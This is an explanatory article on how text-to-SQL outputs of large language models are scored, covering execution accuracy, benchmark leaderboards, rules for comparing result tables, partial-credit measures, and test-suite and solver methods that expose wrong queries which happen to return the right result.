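# How to evaluate whether a large language model writes correct database queries

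## The task, the reference query and the score

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a plain-language question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Banks, hospitals and shops keep their records in such databases, but most people with questions about those records cannot write SQL. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), early systems relied on handwritten templates and rules that worked for one narrow subject but did not carry over to others. Large language models now write the query directly from the question and a description of the database. Researchers usually check the query by running it and comparing the result with that of a query a human wrote for the same question.

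### Tables, schemas and queries

A relational database stores data in tables. Each table has named columns and any number of rows, and each row records one thing, such as a customer or an order. The schema lists the name of every table, its columns, the type of value in each column (number, text, date) and the links between tables, but not the data in the rows.

A shop with two tables is enough to show how a query works and how scoring can go wrong. The first table, `customers`, has three rows:

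| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Ana |

The second, `orders`, has four:

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 11 | 1 | 50 |
| 12 | 2 | 80 |
| 13 | 3 | 20 |

We call this set of rows D1. Customers 1 and 3 are different people with the same name. The `customer_id` column in `orders` links each order to the person who placed it.

An SQL query describes the table the user wants, and the database system computes its rows. The result is always a table, even if it holds a single name. The simplest queries pick columns from one table and keep the rows that meet a condition. In Dave and colleagues' example, "How many orders were placed in 2023?", "how many" becomes a count and "in 2023" becomes a condition on the year column.

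Harder questions usually need joins and aggregates. A join combines rows from different tables that have the same value in a chosen column, so joining `orders` to `customers` on `customer_id` attaches the name Ben to order 12. An aggregate reduces many rows to one value, such as a count, a sum or an average. The database can also compute an aggregate for each group of rows, such as a total per customer.

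Now suppose the shop's owner asks "Who is our top customer?" and wants a name back. The owner might mean the customer who has spent the most money. This query finds that person:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY SUM(o.amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query joins the two tables, groups the rows by customer number (which keeps the two Anas apart), adds up the amounts in each group, sorts the groups from the largest total down and keeps the name in the first row. But the owner might just as well mean the customer who has placed the most orders. That query differs only in the sorting line:

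```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

On D1 both queries return Ana. Customer 1, named Ana, has spent 100, compared with 80 for Ben and 20 for the other Ana, and has placed two orders, while the others have placed one each. A second database, D2, is identical to D1 except that order 12 is for 110 instead of 80. In D2, Ben has spent the most but has still placed only one order.

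| Reading of "top customer" | Result on D1 | Result on D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most money spent | Ana | Ben |
| Most orders placed | Ana | Ana |

The two queries never meant the same thing. D1 simply has no row that tells them apart.

### What the model receives and returns

At a minimum, the model receives the question and the schema. Dave and colleagues write the task as

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

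where $q$ is the question, $S$ the schema and $\hat{Q}$ the query that the model finds most probable given both. Correctness does not appear in the formula. Dave and colleagues add it as a separate requirement: when the database runs $\hat{Q}$, the result must coincide with the answer that the question implies.

A schema alone often doesn't give a model enough information to write a correct query. In one basketball database, the column for a player's position uses the letter C for a center, but a reader can't be sure of that from the column's name. The example comes from BIRD, a benchmark (a fixed collection of questions, databases and reference queries) that Li, Hui and colleagues introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023). To fill such gaps, BIRD supplies a short note of outside knowledge with each question. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 34.88% of the test questions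 correctly without the notes and 54.89% with them, so a BIRD score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had them.

The model returns a query, and the scoring program runs it. Some set-ups let the model run trial queries before returning a final one, so that it can check actual values in the database and fix mistakes.

### How a query gets its mark

For every question in a benchmark, a human has written or approved a reference query, which papers usually call the gold query. The scoring program runs the reference query and the model's query on the same test database and compares the two result tables. If they count as the same, the model gets one point for the question, and otherwise none. The average over all questions is the execution accuracy. In slightly tidied notation, Li and colleagues define it as

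$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V_n$ is the table that the reference query returns for question $n$, $\hat{V}_n$ is the table that the model's query returns, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. There is no partial credit.

To decide whether two results match, BIRD treats each as a set of rows and ignores their order. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on training models for the task, describes this procedure and gives every query 30 seconds to finish. A query that crashes or times out produces no table to compare, so it scores zero.

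Suppose a test has four questions, one of which asks for the top customer and uses the spending query as its reference. A model answers the other three correctly but writes the order-count query for this one. On D1, the two queries return the same result, so the model scores 100%. On D2, the reference returns Ben and the model's query returns Ana, so the same four answers score 75%.

Comparing the text of the queries would not depend on the rows, but it would mark many correct queries as wrong. A programmer could find the biggest spender with a nested query instead of a sort, or list the tables in the other order, and get the same answer on any database without ties. The common method now is to run both queries on one test database. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) say in *ParSEval* that this method is common because it is simple and the main benchmarks use it.

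### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

The *Spider* benchmark (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries, annotated by 11 college students. Its 200 databases cover 138 subjects, such as world geography and concerts, and are small, averaging about 2,000 rows. The official scoring at first compared queries clause by clause because models at the time left out the specific values in conditions, such as a year, and a query without those values cannot give a meaningful result.

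BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 questions over 95 databases. The databases total 33.4 gigabytes, average about 549,000 rows each and keep much of the inconsistent formatting of real data, such as salaries stored as text with a leading currency sign. Data engineers and database students wrote the reference queries. Two of them worked independently on each question, and experts settled the cases where their results differed.

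Spider 2.0, released in 2024, moved to the kind of database that large companies run on cloud systems such as Google's BigQuery and Snowflake. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 632 tasks. Of these, 547 ask only for a query and make up Spider 2.0-Snow and Spider 2.0-Lite, the versions that most groups report on. Eight authors took queries from tutorials and forums, rewrote them so that a model could not answer from memory, and wrote matching questions. At least three annotators reviewed each one.

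Lei and colleagues also compared the scale of the benchmarks' test sets. The last two rows below show their averages. They measured a query's length by counting the words and symbols separated by spaces.

| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 | 547 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 | 152 |
| Columns per database | 27 | 54 | 812 |
| Length of a reference query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 161.8 |

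### Where scores stand

Systems built on GPT-4 had reached 91.2% on Spider by the time Spider 2.0 came out, which left little room to tell good systems apart.

Scores on BIRD have taken longer to rise. GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD's hidden test set in 2023, and the best entry in July 2024 scored 71.83%, according to BIRD's own site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score had reached 82% by late August 2026. Dave and colleagues, writing in November, name Agentar-Scale-SQL as the strongest published system, at 81.67%.

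Systems at the top of BIRD's main ranking typically call a model many times per question to pick out the relevant columns, write several candidate queries, repair the ones that fail and choose a final query. BIRD also runs a separate track for single trained models, which restricts these extra steps. Google Cloud at one point led that track with 76.13%. Google's newer Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% on BIRD in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

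Higher scores have been reported on different questions. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 2,500 BIRD training questions that experts had checked and corrected. They tested it on roughly 500 of BIRD's public development questions, after other researchers had corrected the reference queries. The model scored 91.4% with one query per question and 93.0% with a majority vote over 16. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s on the same corrected set. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's 82%, which comes from other databases and from reference queries that have not had the same correction.

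Spider 2.0 looked very hard at first. The best system at its launch, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the full set of tasks. By May 2026, the top three entries for the Snow version on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard had scored 90.31%, 86.28% and 84.10%. DIN-SQL, a method that scored 55.90% on BIRD with GPT-4 in 2023, is at the bottom of the same leaderboard with 0.00%, using the later GPT-4o.

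Papers usually compare BIRD scores with a human score of 92.96%. Li and colleagues obtained it from the people who were writing the benchmark's reference queries. These annotators had passed an entrance test with at least nine correct queries out of ten. They then worked through eight batches of questions while experts corrected their mistakes, and those batches became the public training and development data. The last two batches became the test set, and the annotators' first, unaided attempts at them scored 92.96%. Two rounds of independent writing and discussion with the experts then turned those attempts into the final references.

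So the figure measures how often a practised specialist's first query agreed with a reference that came from the same group's work. An analyst new to these databases would probably score lower. The annotators also had the notes of outside knowledge, and without them they scored 72.37%. The score with notes is still a reasonable comparison for the leaderboard, since both come from the same test set, and the best systems are about 11 points below it. It is a much looser comparison for the 93.0% on the corrected development questions, which no human has attempted under the same conditions.

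### What a score depends on

A percentage of this kind depends on the references, on the comparison and on random variation between one generation and the next.

On D2, a model that counts orders loses the point if the reference query adds up spending, and vice versa, although both models have given a sensible answer to the owner's question. Most scoring programs store only one reference per question, as Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026). Their example is a request for a list of customers, which a correct query could answer with names, customer numbers or both. Some references are also clearly wrong.

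The comparison depends on the test database and the rule for what counts as the same table. The order-count query passes on D1 but fails on D2. Chen and colleagues warn that a benchmark's single database may lack the rows that expose a mistake, such as duplicates or rows with missing values. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that scoring programs differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results, so two teams can run the same queries and publish different scores.

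The random variation comes from the model, which normally draws each next word at random from the likely candidates and so can write a different query each time it gets the same question. Li and colleagues set this randomness as low as the setting allowed when they tested models on BIRD, but many systems depend on it. Zhu and Choi's majority vote could help only because the 16 queries for a question did not always agree, and it added 1.6 points, or about eight questions out of 500. When asked "Who is our top customer?", a model may add up spending in one attempt and count orders in the next, and only one of those queries would earn the point on D2.

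## How two result tables are compared

### Comparing the text of the queries

The cheapest way to score a query is to compare its text with the reference query, which needs no database at all. Some early benchmarks required the two texts to match character for character. Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, give false fails as the typical error of this method. Suppose the shop's owner asks how big the largest order was. Both of these queries answer correctly:

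```sql
SELECT MAX(amount) FROM orders;

SELECT amount FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Both queries return 80 on D1. If the benchmark's author wrote the first query and the model writes the second, a character-by-character comparison marks the model wrong. *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) uses the same pair of queries on a table of dogs' weights.

Spider's original scoring was more careful. Its program, in the *Spider* repository, splits each query into its clauses (columns, conditions, grouping, sorting and so on) and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the conditions can come in any order. It still marks the pair above as a mismatch, because only one of the two queries has a sorting clause. It also passes some plainly wrong queries. Ascoli and colleagues found that it ignores which columns a join links and the number after LIMIT. It also overlooks most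 uses of DISTINCT, the keyword that removes repeated rows. On BIRD, the program often can't parse a query and counts it as wrong. CodeS, a model trained for text-to-SQL, scored 51.6% on BIRD's development questions by execution and 9.1% by clause match.

Ascoli and colleagues' method, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), parses each query into a tree showing how its parts are nested. It then rewrites both trees into a standard form and checks whether they are identical. Nine rules remove superficial differences such as capitalization, and another 26 handle different constructions with the same meaning. Sixteen of those 26 apply only under a condition, which ETM can usually check against the schema. For example, `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(name)` skips rows without a name, so ETM treats them as equal only if the schema doesn't allow missing names. Even the pair above needs a condition,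 because on an empty table the MAX query returns one row with a missing value and the sorted query returns no rows.

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. A list of rules like ETM's therefore always has gaps, and each gap can cause a false fail. Ascoli and colleagues measured the errors of all three methods on queries from seven systems on Spider and five on BIRD. The ranges run from the best system to the worst:

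| Scoring method | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 10.0–23.0% | 0.0% |
| Clause match | 1.1–6.1% | 3.2–28.9% |
| ETM | 0.0–0.3% | 0.0–2.7% |

The 23.0% is for C3, a method that prompts ChatGPT, on Spider, and the 28.9% is for CodeS on BIRD. These are shares of all questions, so they can be a large part of a low score. On BIRD, C3 scored 42.8% by execution, and 17.5 of those points were false passes. The choice of evaluation method can also change which system ranks higher. On BIRD, SuperSQL scored slightly higher than CodeS by execution (52.1% to 51.6%) but lower by ETM (33.1% to 36.2%).

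Ascoli and colleagues went through the errors by hand to find out which queries were correct. They counted a query as correct if it was equivalent to the reference, given what the schema guarantees. Execution has no false fails in the table because equivalent queries return the same result, whether or not the reference answers the question. If every customer in the database has a name but the schema allows missing names, a query that relies on every name being present counts as wrong, even though it would give the shop's owner the right number today. So some of the queries in the 23.0% would do no harm in practice, and ETM's error rates are low partly because its rules follow the same standard.

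In November 2020, Spider adopted as its official measure a version of execution accuracy that runs each query on several databases.

### From two queries to two tables

A script by the GitHub user vejvarm (2024), adapted from Spider's newer scoring program, implements the steps. Before running anything, it fixes small errors in the model's query, such as a space inside `>=`. It also replaces the current year with 2020, so the answer to a question about "this year" doesn't change.

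The script then runs both queries with a limit of 60 seconds, compared with 30 in *ReToolSQL*. If the model's query crashes or times out, it scores zero here too. If the reference query crashes, the program stops, because the fault is then in the benchmark.

Two optional settings make the test much easier. One removes DISTINCT from both queries. The other copies specific values from the reference into the model's query and accepts the query if any of the resulting versions passes. A model that filters on 2022 can therefore pass when the question asks about 2023. Copying values was reasonable when models couldn't fill them in, but Ascoli and colleagues report that published Spider results still rely on both settings. DAIL-SQL, a method built on GPT-4, had a published score of 86.2%, but they got 82.2% from it. They attribute such gaps partly to these settings and partly to random variation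 between runs.

Next, the program has to convert the values to a common form. One query may return the number 80, another 80.0 and a third the text "80". Most scoring scripts are written in Python, which treats 80 and 80.0 as equal but treats the text "80" as different from both. A query that returns an amount as text therefore fails unless the script converts it first. After that, the program pairs up the columns and compares the rows.

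### Sets, bags and lists

Execution accuracy gives a point when $V_n = \hat{V}_n$, and scoring programs differ in what they take the equals sign to mean. Let $V$ be the reference's table with rows $r_1, \dots, r_k$, let $\hat{V}$ be the model's table with rows $\hat{r}_1, \dots, \hat{r}_m$, and let $c_V(r)$ be the number of times the row $r$ occurs in $V$. Then the two tables are

- equal as sets if $c_V(r) > 0$ exactly when $c_{\hat{V}}(r) > 0$, for every row $r$;
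- equal as bags if $c_V(r) = c_{\hat{V}}(r)$, for every row $r$;
- equal as lists if $k = m$ and $r_i = \hat{r}_i$ for every position $i$.

Tables that are equal as lists are always equal as bags, and tables that are equal as bags are always equal as sets. BIRD compares sets, so its version of execution accuracy is

$$\text{EX}_{\text{BIRD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\{r : c_{V_n}(r) > 0\} = \{r : c_{\hat{V}_n}(r) > 0\}\big).$$

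Say the owner asks for the amount of every order. The reference is `SELECT amount FROM orders`, and the model writes `SELECT DISTINCT amount FROM orders`. On D1 the reference returns 50, 50, 80 and 20, and the model's query returns 50, 80 and 20. As sets, both are {20, 50, 80}, so the model's query is correct under BIRD's rule. As bags they differ, because 50 occurs twice in the reference result and once in the model's. An owner who adds up the column gets 200 from the reference and 150 from the model's query.

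Counting duplicates can also cause a good answer to be marked wrong. If the question is which customer numbers have placed an order, a reference query that omits DISTINCT returns 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model's query that returns each number once gives a tidier answer but fails under the bag rule.

Row order raises a similar problem. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) defends ignoring row order in most cases, because SQL doesn't guarantee any particular order unless the query contains ORDER BY. But if the owner asks for the orders listed from largest to smallest and the model's query doesn't sort them, BIRD's rule still passes the query.

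A common compromise is to compare results as lists when the query calls for sorting and otherwise as bags, which ignore order but count duplicates. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that covers several SQL dialects, does this to catch both wrong order and wrong duplicate counts. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes the usual practice as comparing sets but respecting order where the query specifies sorting.

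Programs have to detect whether order matters, and vejvarm's script does this crudely, by searching for the words "order by" anywhere in the reference query. If they occur only in a nested query, such as one that finds the ten largest orders, the script requires a fixed order for a final table that has none. Ties can cause errors even when the query does sort the final table. Orders 10 and 11 in the shop are both for 50, so a list of order numbers from largest to smallest amount can be 12, 10, 11, 13 or 12, 11, 10, 13. Both are right, but the list rule passes only the one that matches the reference.

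### Which columns, and in what order

Papers contradict each other on whether column order matters in BIRD's comparison. *Fundamental Challenges* reports that BIRD ignores it, while *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) reports that columns must come in the same order as in the reference. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) reports that any difference in row or column order scores zero. The procedure in *ReToolSQL* agrees with *SIRIUS-SQL*. It turns each table into an unordered set of tuples, which are rows whose values have a fixed order. The rows can therefore come in any order, but the columns cannot, because (Ana, 100) and (100, Ana) are different tuples.

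BIRD is therefore strict about column order, which users rarely care about. If the owner asks for each customer's name and total spending, a table with the totals on the left is just as useful. *Fundamental Challenges* found that many of Spider's reference queries don't follow the order of the words in the question, so a model that does follow it can still fail a check that depends on column order.

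Spider's rule ignores column order, but its older and newer programs do this differently. The older one parses the queries to work out which columns correspond, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that it fails on many complex queries. The newer one, as vejvarm's copy shows, uses only the results. It looks for a single rearrangement of the model's columns that makes the whole table match. It tries every rearrangement if there are up to three columns, and if there are more, it samples 20 rows to rule out pairings that can't work. This method occasionally passes a wrong query. For example, if a question asks for opening and closing balances, a query that swaps the two passes, even if it puts the wrong heading on each.

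Both benchmarks fail results with extra columns. If the owner asks for a list of customers and the reference query returns only names, a model that returns names and customer numbers scores zero. A subset rule would pass this result, because it only requires the reference columns to appear in the model's table. However, it would also favor queries that return as many columns as possible, since they are more likely to include the right ones. If the rule allowed missing columns too, a model asked for names and phone numbers could return only the names and still get full credit.

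Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit separates the choice of columns from the rest of the query in another way. It replaces the model's list of columns with the reference's list and runs the altered query. If the altered query returns the reference answer, the model's query found the right rows and differed only in the columns it returned.

### Rounding, missing values, empty tables and ties

Two of the shop's three customers are called Ana. To give the percentage, one query may return 66.666… and another 66.67. Exact comparison treats these as different answers, but some scripts allow a small tolerance. The evaluation script of *rain-SQLCoder*, a text-to-SQL model, uses a comparison function from the Python library pandas, which by default lets decimal numbers differ by about one part in 100,000. This covers the tiny errors of computer arithmetic, but 66.67 is off by five parts in 100,000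 and still fails. A tolerance of one part in 1,000 would accept 66.67, but it would also accept a revenue figure of 1,000,500 when the true figure is 1,000,000.

Databases mark a missing value as NULL. In SQL, comparing NULL with NULL doesn't give "true", but Python treats two missing values as equal, so scripts that compare results in Python usually handle this case sensibly. Deciding whether NULL should match zero is harder. If someone asks how much a customer with no orders has spent, SQL's SUM returns NULL, while a more careful query converts this to 0. Most people would accept either answer, but an exact comparison accepts only the one in the reference result.

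Scripts treat empty results in opposite ways. In vejvarm's script, two empty results always match, even if the queries ask for different columns. D1 has no orders above 500, so if the owner asks which customers have placed an order above 500, a query for orders above 5,000 passes. So does a query for a customer whose name the model has misspelled. *rain-SQLCoder*'s script instead fails the model whenever either result is empty. This stops wrong queries from passing just because both results are empty, but when the correct result is empty, even a correct query fails.

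Ties cause more trouble when a query also limits the number of rows. In the shop's data, orders 10 and 11 tie for second-largest after order 12, so a query ending in `LIMIT 2` returns order 12 and whichever of the tied orders the database reaches first. Two correct queries can therefore return different tables, and comparing them as sets instead of lists doesn't help. For a similar reason, ETM's rules treat "the row whose value equals the maximum" and "the first row after sorting" as equivalent only if the schema guarantees that no value occurs twice. Otherwise, the first query may return several rows and the second only one.

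### Partial credit

Under all of these rules, a table with one wrong cell scores the same as a crash. In June 2024, BIRD introduced a more gradual measure, Soft F1, together with Mini-Dev, a smaller set of 500 questions. As *BAPPA* (2025) defines it, the program goes through corresponding rows and counts the values that match ($m$), the values that occur only in the model's table ($p$) and those that occur only in the reference answer ($g$). Then

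$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{m+p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{m+g}, \qquad \text{Soft F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose the question asks for each customer's name and total spending, and the reference returns (Ana, 100), (Ben, 80) and (Ana, 20). If "corresponding" means first row with first row, second with second and so on, three possible answers score as follows:

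| Model's result | $m$ | $p$ | $g$ | Soft F1 | BIRD's set rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an extra column for customer number | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Number of orders instead of spending | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct rows in reverse order | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

The harmless extra column now lowers the score only slightly. But the query that counts orders gets half a point just for returning the names, and the one with the reversed rows scores a third of a point less than it would under the set rule.

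Models ranked almost the same on Mini-Dev under execution accuracy and Soft F1. Among the 13 older models and systems in BIRD's results for SQLite (a small, widely used database program), only two adjacent entries switched order. BIRD reports that GPT-4 scored 47.80% on execution accuracy and 52.69% on Soft F1.

In *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025) work with aircraft maintenance records and compare whole columns. Their motivating example is a model's query that returns four of the reference query's five rows. Ordinary execution accuracy gives this query zero. If no values repeat, their measure gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5 in every column, for a score of 0.89. They argue that a language model that turns the table into a written answer can often handle a missing row.

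However, their measure checks only whether each value occurs somewhere in the matching column, not whether it is in the right row. If Ana spent 100 and Ben spent 80, a table with the two amounts swapped gets a perfect score of 1, although both rows are wrong.

### The same query under four rules

The toolkit from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, mostly at IBM, includes four versions of execution accuracy. Two cases from the shop are enough to tell them apart. In the first, the owner asks for a list of customers. The reference query returns names, and the model's query returns names and customer numbers. In the second, the owner asks who has placed an order above 500, and both queries return no rows.

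| Version | What it requires | Extra column | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | Exact match, in order if the query sorts | 0 | 1 |
| Non-empty | Exact match, and neither table empty | 0 | 0 |
| Subset non-empty | As above, but columns may be extra or missing | 1 | 0 |
| BIRD | Same set of rows | 0 | 1 |

The first and last versions also treat row order differently. If the reference query sorts its rows and the model's query returns the same rows unsorted, plain execution accuracy gives 0 and BIRD's version gives 1.

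The toolkit also has five measures of the query's text: exact string match, two comparisons of syntax trees, one comparison of individual words and symbols, and a combined measure that passes if any of the other four does. Further measures cover whether the query parses, how long it takes and what it costs. The toolkit can also use a language model as a judge and accept several references per question. In its dashboard, users can list every query that scores 0 under one rule and 1 under another to quickly see how much of a system's error rate comes from the choice of rule.

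### Results from graph databases

SPARQL is a query language for data stored as a network of linked facts instead of tables. SPARQL queries that look up values also return rows, so the definitions of set, bag and list equality still apply, but the values need more preparation. vejvarm's script, which handles both SPARQL and SQL, receives each value as text labeled with its type and converts it to that type, such as a number or date. If a SPARQL row lacks a value for a column, the script inserts Python's marker for a missing value.

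One of the script's conversions can make a correct query fail. The sum of no values is NULL in SQL but 0 in SPARQL, and the script turns a 0 into a missing value if the column's name contains the word "aggregation". If the reference query uses such a name and the model's query names the same column "total", the model's 0 stays a 0 and doesn't match the missing value in the reference result.

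## Wrong queries that return the right result

A query that counts orders is a sensible answer to "Who is our top customer?", even though it fails against the spending reference on D2. The following query is wrong under either reading. It adds up spending but groups the orders by name alone:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.name
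ORDER BY SUM(o.amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Customers 1 and 3 share the name Ana, so this query merges their orders. Both queries return only a name, and the numbers in brackets are the totals behind it:

| Database | Spending reference | Query that groups by name |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Ana (100) | Ana (120) |
| D2 | Ben (110) | Ana (120) |

On D1, the results match, so the faulty query is marked correct. On D2, it returns Ana because of a total of 120, which no single customer has spent.

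Few databases would expose this mistake. If Ben's order in D1 were for an amount $x$ and everything else stayed the same, the reference query would return Ben when $x$ exceeds 100, but the faulty query would return him only when $x$ exceeds 120. Leaving exact ties aside, the two queries give different results only when $x$ is between 100 and 120. If every customer in a database has a different name, the two queries always return the same result, even with a million orders.

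Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database that the schema allows:

$$Q_1 \equiv Q_2 \quad\text{if}\quad Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \ \text{ for every allowed database } D.$$

If two queries return different results on a database, that database is a counterexample, which proves that the queries are not equivalent. Matching results on any number of databases do not prove that they are equivalent.

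ETM's rules have gaps because query equivalence is undecidable in general, which means no program can decide it for every pair of queries. A program could run both queries on every possible database, from the smallest upwards, and it would eventually find a counterexample (a database on which the results differ) if one exists. Otherwise it would run forever, and no general rule gives a size at which it could safely stop. Programs can prove equivalence for restricted kinds of queries, but stricter evaluations of text-to-SQL mostly look for counterexamples.

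### Databases that catch near misses

*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) proposed the method that Spider adopted that year. It prepares a small collection of databases, called a test suite, for each reference query. A model's query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in the suite.

The program first generates near-miss variants of the reference, each with a single change. In one of the paper's examples, the reference finds people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice". Some variants replace 34 with 33, "34 or over" with "over 34", or "Alice" with "Bob". Others return the age instead of the name, or drop a condition. Two changes could cancel out, since "over 33" means the same as "34 or over" for whole numbers. Spider's references have an average of 94 variants each.

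Next, the program generates random databases. It fills the tables in an order that keeps the links between them valid and gives each column values of the right type. A random number would almost never be exactly 34, so the program also includes values from the reference and similar values, such as 35 or "aAlicegg".

Finally, it keeps a database only if the reference query and some variant return different results on it and no database already kept distinguishes the two.

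Zhong and colleagues generated 1,000 random databases for each schema in Spider's development set, which took about a week on 16 processors. These databases distinguished more than 99% of the variants from their reference queries, while Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5%. They kept an average of 42 databases per question. Most of the remaining variants meant the same as their references. One exception came from a query that counts dogs younger than the average age. Changing "younger than" to "no older than" affects the result only if some dog is exactly the average age, and none of the random databases contained such a dog.

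They then used the suites to re-score queries from 21 models submitted to Spider. Checking on a single database gave false passes on 6.5% of questions on average, and on 9.0% for the most affected model. The average rose from 3.6% on easy questions to 11.0% on the hardest. The overall ranking barely changed, but on the hardest questions the single-database check had placed some models below several others that scored worse on the full suite.

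These rates are accurate only if the suite is, so Zhong and colleagues also checked it by hand. They examined 100 queries that had passed the suite but failed a clause-by-clause comparison, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference. This is good evidence that the suite was reliable for the models of 2020. But the suite tests every part of the reference, not every part of the model's query, so a query that is wrong only in some rare case can still pass. Zhong and colleagues had never seen a model write such a query, but they warned that models might do so once researchers started to optimize for the measure.

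The suites can also be too strict, because random data can be unrealistic. In a real basketball game, the team that scores more points always wins. A random database can contain a game that team A won with fewer points, and then a query that uses the score fails against a reference query that uses the recorded winner.

The variants can include the shop's faulty query, since deleting `c.customer_id` from the reference's GROUP BY line produces it. But to catch it, a database needs two customers with the same name whose combined total exceeds that of a customer who spent more than either of them, and random names seldom repeat. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) adapted the method and changed how it fills such columns. If all values in a column are different in the original database and the column's title contains a word like "Name", the program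 treats the values as unique. If no two customers in the shop's original database shared a name, that rule would stop the suite from ever catching the mistake.

The same paper also found that a reference query with many conditions usually returns an empty table or a zero on random data, and so do many wrong queries, which makes them hard to tell apart. Before testing any variants, its program therefore looks for a database on which the reference query returns a nonempty, nonzero result.

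### Searching every small database

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random databases with a solver, a program that either finds unknown values that meet a set of conditions or proves that there are none. The system, SpotIt, describes both queries as conditions, adds the condition that their results differ, and uses the solver to search for a database that meets them all.

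The search needs a limit $K$ on the number of rows in each table. If the solver proves that no allowed database within the limit separates the two queries, they are equivalent up to $K$. The paper's smallest example uses a table `R` with two columns, an `id` and a date of birth, and these queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;

SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

With $K = 1$, the table has a single row. Call its id $x$. The solver receives three conditions:

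- The first query returns $x$ if $x > 1$ and no row otherwise.
- The second query returns $x$ if $x > 2$ and no row otherwise.
- The two results are different.

If $x$ is 1 or less, both results are empty. If $x$ is 3 or more, both contain $x$. The only other whole number is 2, and for it the first query returns a row and the second returns none. The solver finds this value, so the counterexample is a table with one row whose id is 2.

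SpotIt begins with one row per table and raises the limit step by step to five. Whenever the solver proposes a counterexample, SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real database program, because the conditions don't capture every detail of SQL. In one case that failed this check, two posts had no recorded view count. Sorting by views left them in their original order in the solver's version, but SQLite swapped them. The check confirmed between 93% and 96% of the proposed counterexamples, depending on the text-to-SQL system, and searches that found one took under four seconds on average.

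The search must go up to $K = 3$ to find the mistake with the two Anas; a search up to $K = 2$ would report the queries as equivalent. If a shop has only two customers, either their names differ and grouping by name changes nothing, or they share a name and both queries return it. Ties aside, a counterexample therefore needs at least three customers, such as two Anas who have spent 2 each and a Ben who has spent 3. For the top system in the experiment, raising the limit from one to two exposed many more differences, and going beyond three added little. Still, *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that using a solver does not extend a limited search's guarantee beyond its limit.

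Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten systems had written for 1,533 BIRD development questions. SpotIt examined every query that had passed BIRD's own comparison. In a second round, the researchers pooled the counterexamples, so that a database found for one system's query also tested the other systems' queries for the same question. These are the five systems that scored highest under BIRD's comparison, with their ranks in brackets:

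| System | BIRD's comparison | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.32% (1) | 58.80% (3) | 57.82% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 59.84% (1) | 59.13% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 55.87% (6) | 55.02% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 59.45% (2) | 59.00% (2) |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.17% (5) | 58.54% (4) | 57.95% (3) |

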